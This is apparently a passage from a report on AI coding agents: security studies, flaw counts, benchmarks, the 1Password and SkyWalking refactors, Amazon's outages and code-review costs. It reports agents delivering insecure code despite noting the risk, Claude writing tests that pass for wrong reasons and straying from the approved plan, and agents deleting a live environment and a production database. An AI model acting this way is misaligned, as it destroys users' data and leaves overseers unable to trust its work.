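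The other set had 20 pairs of tasks from five real projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing length check can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained such a flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a description. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the safety check in one task of each pair but not the other. They then tested the program with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

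In the C and C++ tasks, agents wrote secure code far less often when similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell from 91% to 42%. In the backend tasks, which covered three models, the gap averaged 7.8 points. Insecure similar code lowered the score there by 3.4 points compared with no similar code, and secure similar code raised it by 4.4.

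Sun and colleagues explain the difference by how much the agent needs the surrounding code. It could build a backend application without reading the code around it, but it had to study nearby code to fill in a missing part of a C project. Most changes to a running system, including changes to login, are more like the C tasks in this respect. However, the C tasks tested memory errors, and with 20 pairs the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence closest to login comes from the backend tasks, where poorly protected credentials were among the three types of flaw that spread most.

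When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request on professional teams, the gap in the C tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. In the backend tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of good neighbouring code, so agents seemed to rely less on all existing code rather than identifying the bad parts.

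Sun and colleagues took C and C++ implementations that contained the flaw and asked the agent that wrote each one whether the code had any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in its final message for 11.8% of its flawed implementations, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

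This suggests that teams should ask for a separate security review after the agent finishes. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be faulty, so they didn't measure how often an agent would raise false alarms. In Deng and colleagues' tests, asking the agent in the original prompt to review its changes lowered the rate only from 25.7% to 23.8%. In a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. A review that only produces remarks won't help unless something blocks the change until somebody deals with them.

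### Counting flaws in the public record

Hanqing Zhao and colleagues at Georgia Tech examine vulnerabilities that others have already found and published. By spring 2026, they had confirmed 74 in which an AI coding tool wrote the vulnerable code. They classed 14 as critical and 25 as high severity, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. The website of their project, Vibe Security Radar, lists the four main steps of its method.

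1. A program collects public security advisories and finds the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file, to trace the flaw back to the commit that introduced it.
3. It looks for an AI tool's signature in that commit, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
4. A language model studies the fix to work out the cause, then judges whether the signed commit really introduced the flaw.

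The total is a lower bound mainly because of the third step. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, and developers can delete a signature. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, that OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on vibe coding, has over 300 security advisories, but the team can link only about 20 of them to AI. The count also excludes closed-source software and flaws without a public fix. Only 24% of the advisories on the project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, had a public fix.

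Zhao estimates that the real number in open-source software is five to ten times the 74 counted, or roughly 400 to 700. Zhao extrapolated this from projects such as OpenClaw, so it is much less certain than the 74. Better detection of signatures wouldn't settle the real number either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) combined several detection methods and still got only a minimum for the number of commits made with Claude Code.

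Some of the 74 may also be misattributed in the second step, because automatic tracing of this kind is unreliable, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026). Tracing should be especially hard for a missing check, because the fix adds a line and leaves no old line to trace. Flaws like the unguarded WebSocket are therefore probably underrepresented.

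The count still includes clear failures of access control. One part of OpenClaw identified permitted senders by display name, which senders could change, so an attacker could copy the name of someone on the list. In another part, an empty list of permitted users let everyone in.

The researchers found about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. Developers were also using agents much more by then. Zhao said Claude Code alone had made over 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month. These figures therefore can't show whether agents write more flaws per line than people do, or whether newer agents are worse than older ones.

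### How much newer models have improved

Tests on a fixed set of tasks are better suited to that comparison, and they show improvement. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* uses tasks from real Python projects where the original code once needed a security fix. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, asks agents to follow good security practice but doesn't tell them about the past flaw. It then checks whether the new code works and whether it passes hidden security tests.

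In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in DryRun's test, wrote code that was both working and secure in 12.3% of tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 5.0%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 36.9% and GPT-6 Astra 34.1% (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*). Some of the gain came from code that worked more often, but the secure share of working code also rose, from about 18% for Sonnet 4.6 to 42% for Fable 5.1.

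In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families on short, self-contained programming tasks and found the same trend. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. No family closed the gap between working code and secure code, and some of the newest models made memory and arithmetic errors that their predecessors had avoided.

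Some common security mistakes may be disappearing from AI-written code. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) examined 16 programs by Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An initial search for four such faults, including weak password storage and secrets written into the code, found none. A search using a longer list found some, including a debugging tool that Fable 5 had left reachable, which an attacker could have used to run commands on the server. The number of flaws found therefore depends partly on which ones reviewers look for.

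Better scores also don't remove the need to read the code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1's benchmark run produced verified secure fixes for about $10 each but also created about $7,800 of human review, because nobody can tell which patches are secure without reading them all. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which wants to sell a cheaper way to check patches, but the problem remains at any success rate well short of 100%.

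Current agents have the most trouble avoiding flaws that depend on a decision nobody has written down. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code in only 25.1%. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases, so most everyday code should do better. But agents almost never avoided the weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. For example, the company has to decide whether a support worker may open any customer's invoice, and an agent can't work out that rule from code that has never enforced one.

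## Two refactors of mature systems: 1Password and Apache SkyWalking

Agents also run into unwritten rules when they restructure software already in use, and many of those rules concern the order of the steps. Two teams have described such work in detail. 1Password, whose password manager has millions of customers, began splitting up its main server program. Apache SkyWalking, an open-source tool that monitors other software, replaced the engine that runs its users' rules.

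Both accounts come from the teams themselves. 1Password also sells security products for AI agents, and outsiders can't check its figures because its server code is private. SkyWalking develops in public, so anyone can compare the maintainer's account with the code, the release notes and the bugs found later.

### Working out what to move first

1Password's server program, B5, is a monolith, a single program of several million lines of Go that contains most of the product's functions. It still performs well, but the company wants to split some parts into separate services that can grow independently. *What we learned using AI agents to refactor a monolith* (Wang, Duso and Valencik, 2026) describes how 1Password used agents to plan and carry out the split.

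They began by working out which part to take out first. To analyze the code's structure, they used static single assignment, which rewrites a program so that each variable is assigned only once, making it easier to trace where data goes. They also parsed the database queries to see which parts of the program use which tables, and connected the agents to DataDog, a monitoring service, to see which parts depend on each other in production.

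The resulting order was Vault, then Billing, then authentication and authorization, and Identity remained as the core. Vault came first because it already had its own interface, data and security boundary. Wang and colleagues say experienced engineers would have proposed much the same order, so the analysis mainly provided evidence for it.

The agents helped write the analyser that drew this map, an ordinary program that produces the same map from the same code every time. If a model had read the code and described its structure, two runs could have produced different maps, and the engineers would have had to decide which one to trust.

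Wang and colleagues say the order affects correctness, because a wrong sequence can cause subtle failures that are hard to detect and harder to undo. They don't give an example, but suppose Billing calculates a customer's price by counting rows in Vault's tables. If the team extracts Billing first, the new service keeps reading those tables. When Vault later moves to its own database, the old tables stop receiving new rows. Billing's queries still succeed, but the count is out of date and the customer pays the wrong amount.

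If Vault moves first, the team has to replace Billing's direct query with a call to Vault's interface while Billing is still inside the monolith, where the existing tests cover it. Billing then moves out with that call already in place.

### Three thousand small repairs

While the analysis was under way, 1Password gave agents a cleanup task that had been in the backlog for years. The server started database transactions with a function called MustBegin, which panics if it fails. In Go, a panic abruptly stops the work in progress. That helped developers notice database problems early on, but in production the server should return an ordinary error when a connection times out. More than 3,000 places in the production and test code called MustBegin.

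The team prepared the work in four steps:

1. A program used the code analysis to list every call in a manifest.
2. The engineers sorted the calls into a small number of patterns and wrote a template for each.
3. They wrote a playbook that told the agents how to apply the templates, which mistakes to expect, and when to stop and ask a person instead of guessing.
4. Several agents then worked in parallel, each in its own copy of the repository so that their edits couldn't collide.

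The agents finished in a matter of hours. The team spent most of its time on the tools and the written instructions.

This task suited agents unusually well. People had already made the one design decision, how the server should behave when the database is unavailable. The agents could change each call without affecting the others, so a mistake would usually stay inside one function. The manifest listed every call, so the team could tell whether the agents had missed any, which guarded against the partial fixes that Deng and colleagues found.

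Duso, who runs 1Password's platform engineering, gave a similar account in Aviator's *AI Engineering is Just Systems Engineering* (2026). The team first tried simple instructions, but the models soon lost track of the code. An engineer then used AI to build a tool that mapped more than 900 endpoints, the addresses at which the server accepts requests, and the data behind each one. Within about seven days the team had a detailed specification and a plan for 17 agents to refactor one component. The agents took four hours, and people checked the pull requests before merging them.

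Duso doesn't say whether this was the MustBegin cleanup or the extraction of a service. Aviator, which sells tools for verifying code, advertises the interview as "a four-hour monolith refactor" and credits the planning beforehand. The four hours cover only the agents' run, not the week of preparation or the review afterwards.

### Moving a service out

1Password then had agents extract a relatively small service from the monolith, and the productivity gain dropped to about 20–30%. The work involved changing the database structure, the code that reads and writes the data, and the order of deployments while the monolith kept using some of the same tables. Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake.

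The most dangerous one came up while the team was adding a column of UUIDs, long identifiers that separate systems can generate without producing duplicates. The team had to change the code that inserts new rows so that it writes a UUID each time, and run a backfill, a one-off job that fills in UUIDs for existing rows. The agent tried to run the backfill before changing the code.

The table shows what happens to four invented rows under both orders of the two steps. In each case, the first step runs on Monday and the second on Wednesday, and a customer creates row 3 on Tuesday.

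| Row | Created | Backfill Monday, new insert code Wednesday | New insert code Monday, backfill Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last year | 7c1e, from the backfill | 7c1e, from the backfill |
| 2 | Last month | b920, from the backfill | b920, from the backfill |
| 3 | Tuesday | empty | 4fa8, at creation |
| 4 | Thursday | d356, at creation | d356, at creation |

In the agent's order, row 3 is inserted after the backfill but before the new insert code is in place, so it never gets a UUID. The database accepts the row because the column has to allow empty values until the backfill has filled in the old rows. If the new service looks up records by UUID, it can't find row 3, and the customer's data disappears without an error message. Wang and colleagues call this silent data loss.

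A reviewer would have trouble seeing this mistake because both orders end with the same code, and the insert function and the backfill are each correct. Tests that start from a fresh database will pass, since the gap exists only on a live system between two deployments. Even in the right order, the backfill has to wait until the last old copy of the program has stopped inserting rows, because companies usually replace running copies one by one. The team can then make the column mandatory, which will fail if any row still lacks a value.

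Changes to login need the same attention to order, since people who logged in before the switch are still using the old method.

The agent also treated shared tables as if the new service owned them, which would have caused conflicts at deployment. Suppose the monolith and the new service both read an accounts table, and the agent renames one of its columns. The service's tests pass because the agent has updated the service's queries, but in production every monolith query that uses the old name fails. The agent can't tell from the service's code alone that it must not rename the column, because that depends on what else uses the table.

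Wang and colleagues gave the agent explicit instructions about ordering and constraints, but it still made both kinds of mistake. They concluded that a written specification must be turned into something that limits what the agent can do. They recommend having agents help build analysers and manifests that people can check, then restricting later work to what these contain. Some teams go further and write architecture rules that a program checks on every change.

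In the remaining mistake, the agent didn't know the format of an identifier and guessed that it was a ULID. ULIDs are the same size as UUIDs but begin with their creation time, so sorting them as text sorts them by age. The agent carried this assumption through a series of changes, and the team had to roll back the whole session.

Correcting one line wouldn't have been enough, because later changes depended on the guess. For example, code that trusts the format might sort records by identifier to find the newest, and tests the agent writes on the same assumption will pass. The instructions for the MustBegin task had told agents when to stop and ask. Here the agent evidently didn't recognise that it was guessing.

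It's unclear how much time the agents saved overall. Wang, now 1Password's chief technology officer, said in Dev Interrupted's *Can agents keep a secret?* (2026) that agents had made the refactoring "50 to 60% faster", about twice the figure in the company's written account four months earlier. The higher figure may include the analysis of the codebase, which Wang was describing at the time and which agents do much faster than people. Neither source explains how the company measured the gain. The written figure seems the better estimate for extracting a service, since the company gave it for that task.

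By that interview in August 2026, 1Password had moved two or three services out of the monolith. Wang said a person must review and sign off on every change to the core repository, and that people stay involved in any decision the company can't easily reverse. 1Password still does much of its cryptography by hand.

### Replacing SkyWalking's rule engine

SkyWalking's refactor was larger, but its team had a way to check the work that 1Password lacked. The project is nine years old and has hundreds of production deployments. Its users write short rules in three small languages to calculate measurements, process logs and match related services. SkyWalking used to run these rules with Groovy, a scripting language for the Java platform. A fourth language, for analysing requests, already had a faster engine that turned its rules directly into Java bytecode, the instructions the Java platform runs.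 Wu Sheng, the maintainer who led the work, decided to move the other three to the same design.

Apache SkyWalking's *DSL Compiler Design* gives the reasons. The server compiled over 1,250 Groovy expressions every time it started, and Groovy slowed the processing of every batch of incoming measurements. A typo in a rule could go unnoticed until that rule received real data.

*Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* is a maintainer's account of refactoring Apache SkyWalking with Claude Code, which wrote most of roughly 77,000 changed lines in ten major pull requests over about five weeks in early 2026. The maintainer estimates that the work would otherwise have taken a senior engineer five to eight months. It included new internal queues that reduced the number of queue threads from 36 to 15.

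wu-sheng's pull request for the new engine, *Replace Groovy DSL runtime with ANTLR4 + Javassist*, lists 537 files and about 40,000 added lines, mostly test data and generated files. Even so, nobody was going to read all of that line by line, so the project needed another way to check it.

### A plan that changed before it shipped

The maintainer used Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes an approach before changing any files. The maintainer reviewed and revised the plan before Claude wrote the code. The agent was good at tracing how the existing code fitted together, but the maintainer had to supply the design principles and the limits. Claude could replace anything inside the engine, but the rule languages, configuration settings and metric names had to stay exactly the same because users' dashboards and alerts relied on them.

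Wu (2026), in *Add Groovy replacement plan for MAL, LAL, and Hierarchy scripts*, publicly committed one version of the plan, a 912-line document with Claude as co-author. It divides the work into seven phases and lists the files to change, the tests to write and the risks. It proposes a translator that would turn the rules into Java code when developers built the software. A separate edition of SkyWalking already had a working version.

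This plan could have broken users' settings. The rules that match related services are in a configuration file that users can edit. The new code would have read only each rule's name, looked up a built-in version and ignored the text. Anyone who had changed the text would have got the standard behaviour again, with no error. The document openly states that the text would become documentation only.

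SkyWalking released a different design, in which the server compiles the rule text at startup. The project hasn't said whether the problem with edited rules was a reason for the change. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Distribution Policy*, the new design made a 10,000-line translator unnecessary.

Apache SkyWalking's *How AI Changed the Economics of Architecture* (2026) argues that the main benefit of using agents for this kind of work is being able to throw designs away. The separate edition had been stuck for years because the maintainers didn't have the resources to try several designs. With agents, they could build each one, run it and drop the weak ones. People still decided which work to do in advance, what to leave configurable and which parts to keep. The argument is plausible, and the discarded translator supports it, but the project made no comparable attempt without AI in the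 same period.

Unlike the chatbot's unrequested database, this design was documented before most of the code was written, and the maintainer could reject it without losing much work.

### Running the old engine beside the new one

The maintainer wanted mechanical proof that the new engine behaved like the old one, and designed the test before Claude wrote the engine. For each rule that ships with SkyWalking, the test works like this:

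1. Compile the rule with the Groovy engine, run it on sample data and keep the output.
2. Compile the same rule with the new engine and run it on the same data.
3. Compare the outputs field by field, and fail if anything differs.

The test also fails if the old engine can't run a rule, so a broken comparison can't go unnoticed. It covered 1,229 measurement expressions, 31 filters, 28 of 29 log scripts, and four matching rules.

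If a rule uses a measurement that isn't in the sample data, both engines return nothing and the outputs match. The plan calls this vacuous agreement and specifies realistic inputs to prevent it. The pull request includes 73 files of sample data for this purpose, and rules without a file get automatically generated data.

This method uses the old engine's output as the correct answer, so nobody has to specify one. That suits a refactor, which is supposed to keep behaviour the same. 1Password had no such reference for its extracted service, because the risk lay in the steps between the old arrangement and the new one.

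Every pull request also had to pass end-to-end tests, which start the whole server with a real database. Gemini reviewed the pull requests for faults such as missing checks and concurrency problems. The maintainer used Codex to review Claude's tests.

### What went wrong during the work

When Claude hit something that conflicted with the plan, it tended to improvise a workaround instead of stopping, and the result no longer followed the design. This happened regularly, so approving the plan at the start wasn't enough. The maintainer learned to watch for it, cancel the task, correct the plan and start again.

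Claude also sometimes wrote code that passed the tests for the wrong reasons. It might handle the tested case with a special trick instead of a general method, or ignore the patterns used in the rest of the project. The output was right, but other contributors would have struggled to extend the code. The maintainer found these cases by reading the code.

Codex caught a more serious version of this. Claude had made wrong assumptions and then written tests that expected the wrong behaviour, so everything passed. An agent that writes both the code and the expected answers can make the same mistake in both, much as 1Password's agent carried its guess about ULIDs through a whole session. The old-versus-new comparison avoided this problem because Claude couldn't choose what the Groovy engine would return.

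### What the comparison missed

The new engine came out in Apache SkyWalking 10.4.0. According to the release notes, it ran measurement rules about 6.8 times as fast as Groovy and log rules about 2.8 times as fast.

The same notes include a breaking change to the log language. The project removed two constructs, and a log rule now saves nothing unless it contains an explicit instruction to save. People made this choice and told users how to adapt their rules. But the change violates the maintainer's rule that everything users see must stay identical, and the design document still describes the languages as completely unchanged.

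Other differences were accidental. The notes for version 11.0.0, in which Apache SkyWalking lists its later fixes, include several faults in the new engine:

- It joined two numbers as text instead of adding them, so 400 plus 700 became 400700. Conditions that limited the total never took effect.
- Groovy's fallback operator supplies a substitute when a value is missing or is an empty piece of text. The new engine supplied one only when the value was missing.
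- It accepted two statements in log rules that it had never implemented, and a rule that used one failed when the server started.

All three involve fairly basic behaviour. The comparison ran only the project's existing rules and data, so it presumably never reached these cases. Users who write their own rules are more likely to encounter them.

The most instructive fault concerned counters, measurements that normally only go up, such as the total bytes a server has sent. To calculate a rate, the engine subtracts an earlier reading from the current one. It keeps the earlier readings in a store that all the rules share and needs a key to find the right one for each counter.

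At first, the new engine used the name of the rule's result and the counter's labels as the key. If one rule read two counters with the same labels, they shared a key, and the engine could subtract one counter's reading from the other's. The project fixed this by replacing the result's name in the key with the counter's name. But then two rules that read the same family of counters could share a key if each rule dropped the label that told its counters apart.

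According to Apache SkyWalking's *11.1.0* notes, an idle message server appeared to perform about 9,000 memory clean-ups a minute. Suppose one clean-up counter stands at 9,050 and another at 50, and neither has moved for an hour. The true rate is zero, but the engine subtracts 50 from 9,050. On the project's demonstration system, the database's outgoing network traffic read zero, and its incoming traffic read as low as minus 778 megabytes a second. The project found ten such collisions across about 25 of its own rules. The key now includes both the rule and the counter.

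The notes don't cover whether the Groovy engine had read these counters correctly. According to them, the project's comparison suite couldn't have caught the fault because it cleared the shared store before every rule, so no two rules could interfere. Clearing the store is normal practice because it keeps one failed test from affecting the next, but in production all the rules share the store. As with the unguarded WebSocket in DryRun's games, the fault was in how the parts fitted together, though each worked by itself.

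According to its commit log, SkyWalking stopped comparing the old Groovy engine with the new one immediately after releasing 10.4.0, and its tests now check the new engine against expected values stored in files. Keeping the comparison would have meant maintaining the Groovy engine indefinitely, and the breaking change had already made the two log languages differ. The drawback is that a person or an agent now has to write the expected values, and Claude had already written some that matched its own mistakes.

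## Amazon's outages and the senior sign-off rule

SkyWalking's maintainer knew the whole system, planned the work and stopped Claude when it strayed from the plan. A company with thousands of engineers can't assign someone like that to every change. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon chose a simpler safeguard for its online shop, requiring a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. The article followed trouble in both Amazon's cloud business and its shop.

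### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their AWS costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people cited in a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarized.

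An environment is the set of servers, settings and permissions that a program runs on. Engineers usually describe it in scripts, so they can delete a faulty test environment and quickly build a clean one. If they do the same to a live system, customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

Amazon said in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", meaning that someone had wrongly set up a role, the set of permissions that a person or program works under in AWS. It said that the disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, that no customer contacted the company about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

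These accounts are compatible. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do, and Amazon explains why it was able to do it. The misconfigured role is also the part Amazon could fix most reliably. But calling Kiro's involvement a "coincidence" goes too far, because the role only made the deletion possible and Kiro chose it. An engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a service that customers were using, though people have made that mistake too. Amazon hasn't published the instructions its engineers gave Kiro, so a careless request may have led to the rebuild.

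Amazon employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, in the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its public statement the day after the report appeared, the company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent if the incident affected only Amazon's internal systems.

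After the December disruption, AWS began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems, and it added staff training. The review requirement suits the failure because it applies before an agent can act on a live system.

### Two versions of the March outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The worst lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

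Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shop, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a recent "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system or many users. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI without established safeguards among the contributing factors. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The reports don't establish whether the deleted reference was wrong or embarrassing.

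Amazon published a second rebuttal, which said the meeting reviewed a few unrelated outages from one week. According to Amazon, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

The two versions disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and use different categories. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, Roytburg reports, while Amazon's denial covers one week's outages. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI had contributed to the longer trend.

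Amazon's claim that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because the same statement blames wrong advice from an AI tool. An outdated page can also mislead a person who reads it, but that person may notice the date or ask a colleague whether the page still applies. An AI tool's answer drawn from the page can hide the signs that the page is outdated.

Job cuts are another possible cause. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs, but Amazon disputes this. The company had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January alone. The cuts may also have removed some of the people who knew which wiki pages were out of date.

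### Acting, advising and designing

None of these incidents shows an agent making an architectural decision. Kiro deleted a live environment and planned to recreate it. In the shop outage, an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. A poor design usually causes trouble more slowly. If an agent picks the wrong login method for a billing service, the service may work for a year before somebody tries to block a stolen account and can't. Amazon's outages are therefore little use for judging agents as designers, but they do help in judging which human checks work.

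When an agent acts on a live system, a check has to come before the action. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes an agent that deleted a start-up's production database and every volume backup in April 2026, with a single request and in nine seconds. Nobody could have stepped in that quickly, so only narrower permissions or a compulsory pause before destructive commands would have helped.

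An AI tool's advice is harder to control because the resulting change may not show that the tool contributed. A senior engineer reviewing the change sees what the junior engineer typed, and may not know that it relies on an old wiki page. Unless the reviewer knows from experience that the procedure has changed, the author would have to record where the advice came from for the reviewer to catch the error.

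In explaining the wiki incident, Amazon also said its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Approval doesn't solve that problem, but a company can limit the spread by releasing a change to a small share of users first and stopping automatically if errors rise. That works whether the mistake came from a junior engineer, a senior one or an agent.

### What became of the rule

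The Financial Times attributes the sign-off rule to Treadwell's briefing note. But Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). In a public statement, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

Amazon seems to have tightened its process in another way. Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shop, according to CNBC reporting cited by Roytburg. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them had to get two reviews and document each change before deployment. The reset applied to these systems whether a person or an AI wrote the code,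 so Amazon could truthfully deny having special rules for AI users while still requiring more approvals.

It is better to decide which changes need extra review by the system they affect than by whether AI helped write them. A rule for AI-assisted changes needs a definition of "AI-assisted", and it would soon cover nearly everything at a company where most engineers use these tools every week. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least weekly. The reported rule also exempted senior engineers, who make mistakes with agents too. Varda, for example, was the lead engineer of Cloudflare's platform when he missed the redirect check. Requiring two reviews for a payment system and fewer for an internal dashboard at least puts the effort where a fault would do the most harm.

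Documenting changes also helps, particularly if the author has to state the reason for a change and the source of any advice. A reviewer who reads "following the procedure on this wiki page" can open the page and see that it's old.

### The hours that sign-off takes

When a rule requires people to read code, the time needed is the number of lines divided by their reading speed. Guidance on code inspection usually puts careful reading at a few hundred lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 100 hours to read 30,000 lines, which is two and a half 40-hour weeks with no other work. The same review takes 150 hours at 200 lines an hour and 60 hours at 500.

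One person reading 300 lines an hour would have needed about 257 hours to read the roughly 77,000 changed lines in SkyWalking's refactor, or 51 hours a week for the five weeks the refactor took.

Under the reported Amazon rule, the two senior engineers on a hypothetical team of eight would have to approve everything the other six produce with agents.

| Lines per junior or mid-level engineer per week | Lines to review | Hours at 300 lines an hour | Hours per senior engineer |
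|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 18,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 50 |

In the first row, review takes a quarter of each senior engineer's week, which is heavy but possible. In the second, it takes most of the week, and in the last, it is impossible. If every change needs two reviews, the review hours double.

Reviewers can reduce these hours by reading faster. Woodruff describes a developer who approves a 300-line pull request after ten minutes, which is 1,800 lines an hour. At that speed, each senior engineer in the last row would need only about eight hours a week, but the company would get little more than a record of who approved the change. Woodruff argues that most teams start reviewing this way without deciding to, because their companies count features shipped and never reward anyone for sending back a change they couldn't explain.

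Line count is a crude measure of how long a review takes. When 1Password's agents replaced more than 3,000 calls to one function, a reviewer could have read the handful of templates, checked the list of calls and sampled the results. But other changes take much longer to review than their size suggests. Finding the unguarded WebSocket in DryRun's games required reading well beyond the changed lines. Three hundred lines an hour is probably too fast for login code.

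A team whose agents write 30,000 lines a week has to decide which lines people will read. Mechanical edits and generated test data can mostly go to automatic checks. Senior engineers can then spend their time slowly reading the code for permissions, data migrations and the interfaces between services.

### How much reviewers catch

Even careful review catches only some faults, and there is much more evidence about reviewers' impressions than about what they find. *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* (Express Computer, 2026) describes a survey of 200 US technology managers commissioned by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more incidents once the code was live. 62% said their teams often trusted AI-generated code enough to ship it without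 checking every line. Some of the extra incidents may come from shipping more code, but a reviewer's good impression still seems to be weak evidence that the code will work reliably in production.

Woodruff cites measurements from two other companies. One of them, Faros AI, studied about 22,000 developers and found that on teams that used AI heavily, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and median review time rose about fivefold. Because the incident figure is a rate, more pull requests alone can't explain the increase, though larger ones might. Reviews could have taken longer because reviewers read more carefully or because the queue was longer.

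CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-generated ones and 6.45 in the human ones. These averages exclude issues the reviewers missed.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing in advance where the faults are, as Sun and colleagues did in the test where agents found about 70% of the flaws in their own code. If a second reviewer also caught 70%, and the two made unrelated mistakes, 9% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3) would get past both. In practice their mistakes overlap, because both read the same changed lines and tend to miss the same absent checks. SkyWalking's maintainer reduced the overlap by having Codex review the tests that Claude wrote. A human reviewer who knows the system's history, such as which wiki pages are obsolete, reduces it further, since that knowledge often isn't in the code.

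### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations had serious outages within a week, and many people suspected AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) and TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) collect the causes the organisations gave, which have little in common.

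| Organisation | What failed | Official cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other office services | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration | The network behind US air traffic | Overloaded older equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transfers | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update |
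| National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI as a cause. The others denied any sign of a cyberattack, which doesn't rule out AI, and gave causes that didn't involve AI.

The change that caused Microsoft's failure had passed the company's normal checks. In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that direct traffic to its office services. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the update contained a defect that caused lock contention under heavy load. A lock makes other parts of a program wait while one part uses something, and when enough of them are waiting, a server stops responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly tested on older ones with fewer. The company released the update gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more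 than three months without trouble.

On 12 November, an automatic system moved Microsoft Teams traffic onto the gateway that also handled email. About 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason when North America reached its busiest hours. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, apply a fix and restart them again.

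To predict the outage from the July change, a reviewer would have had to consider the new hardware, the traffic shift and the missing capacity together. More careful sign-off probably wouldn't have prevented the outage, but load tests on the newer machines might have.

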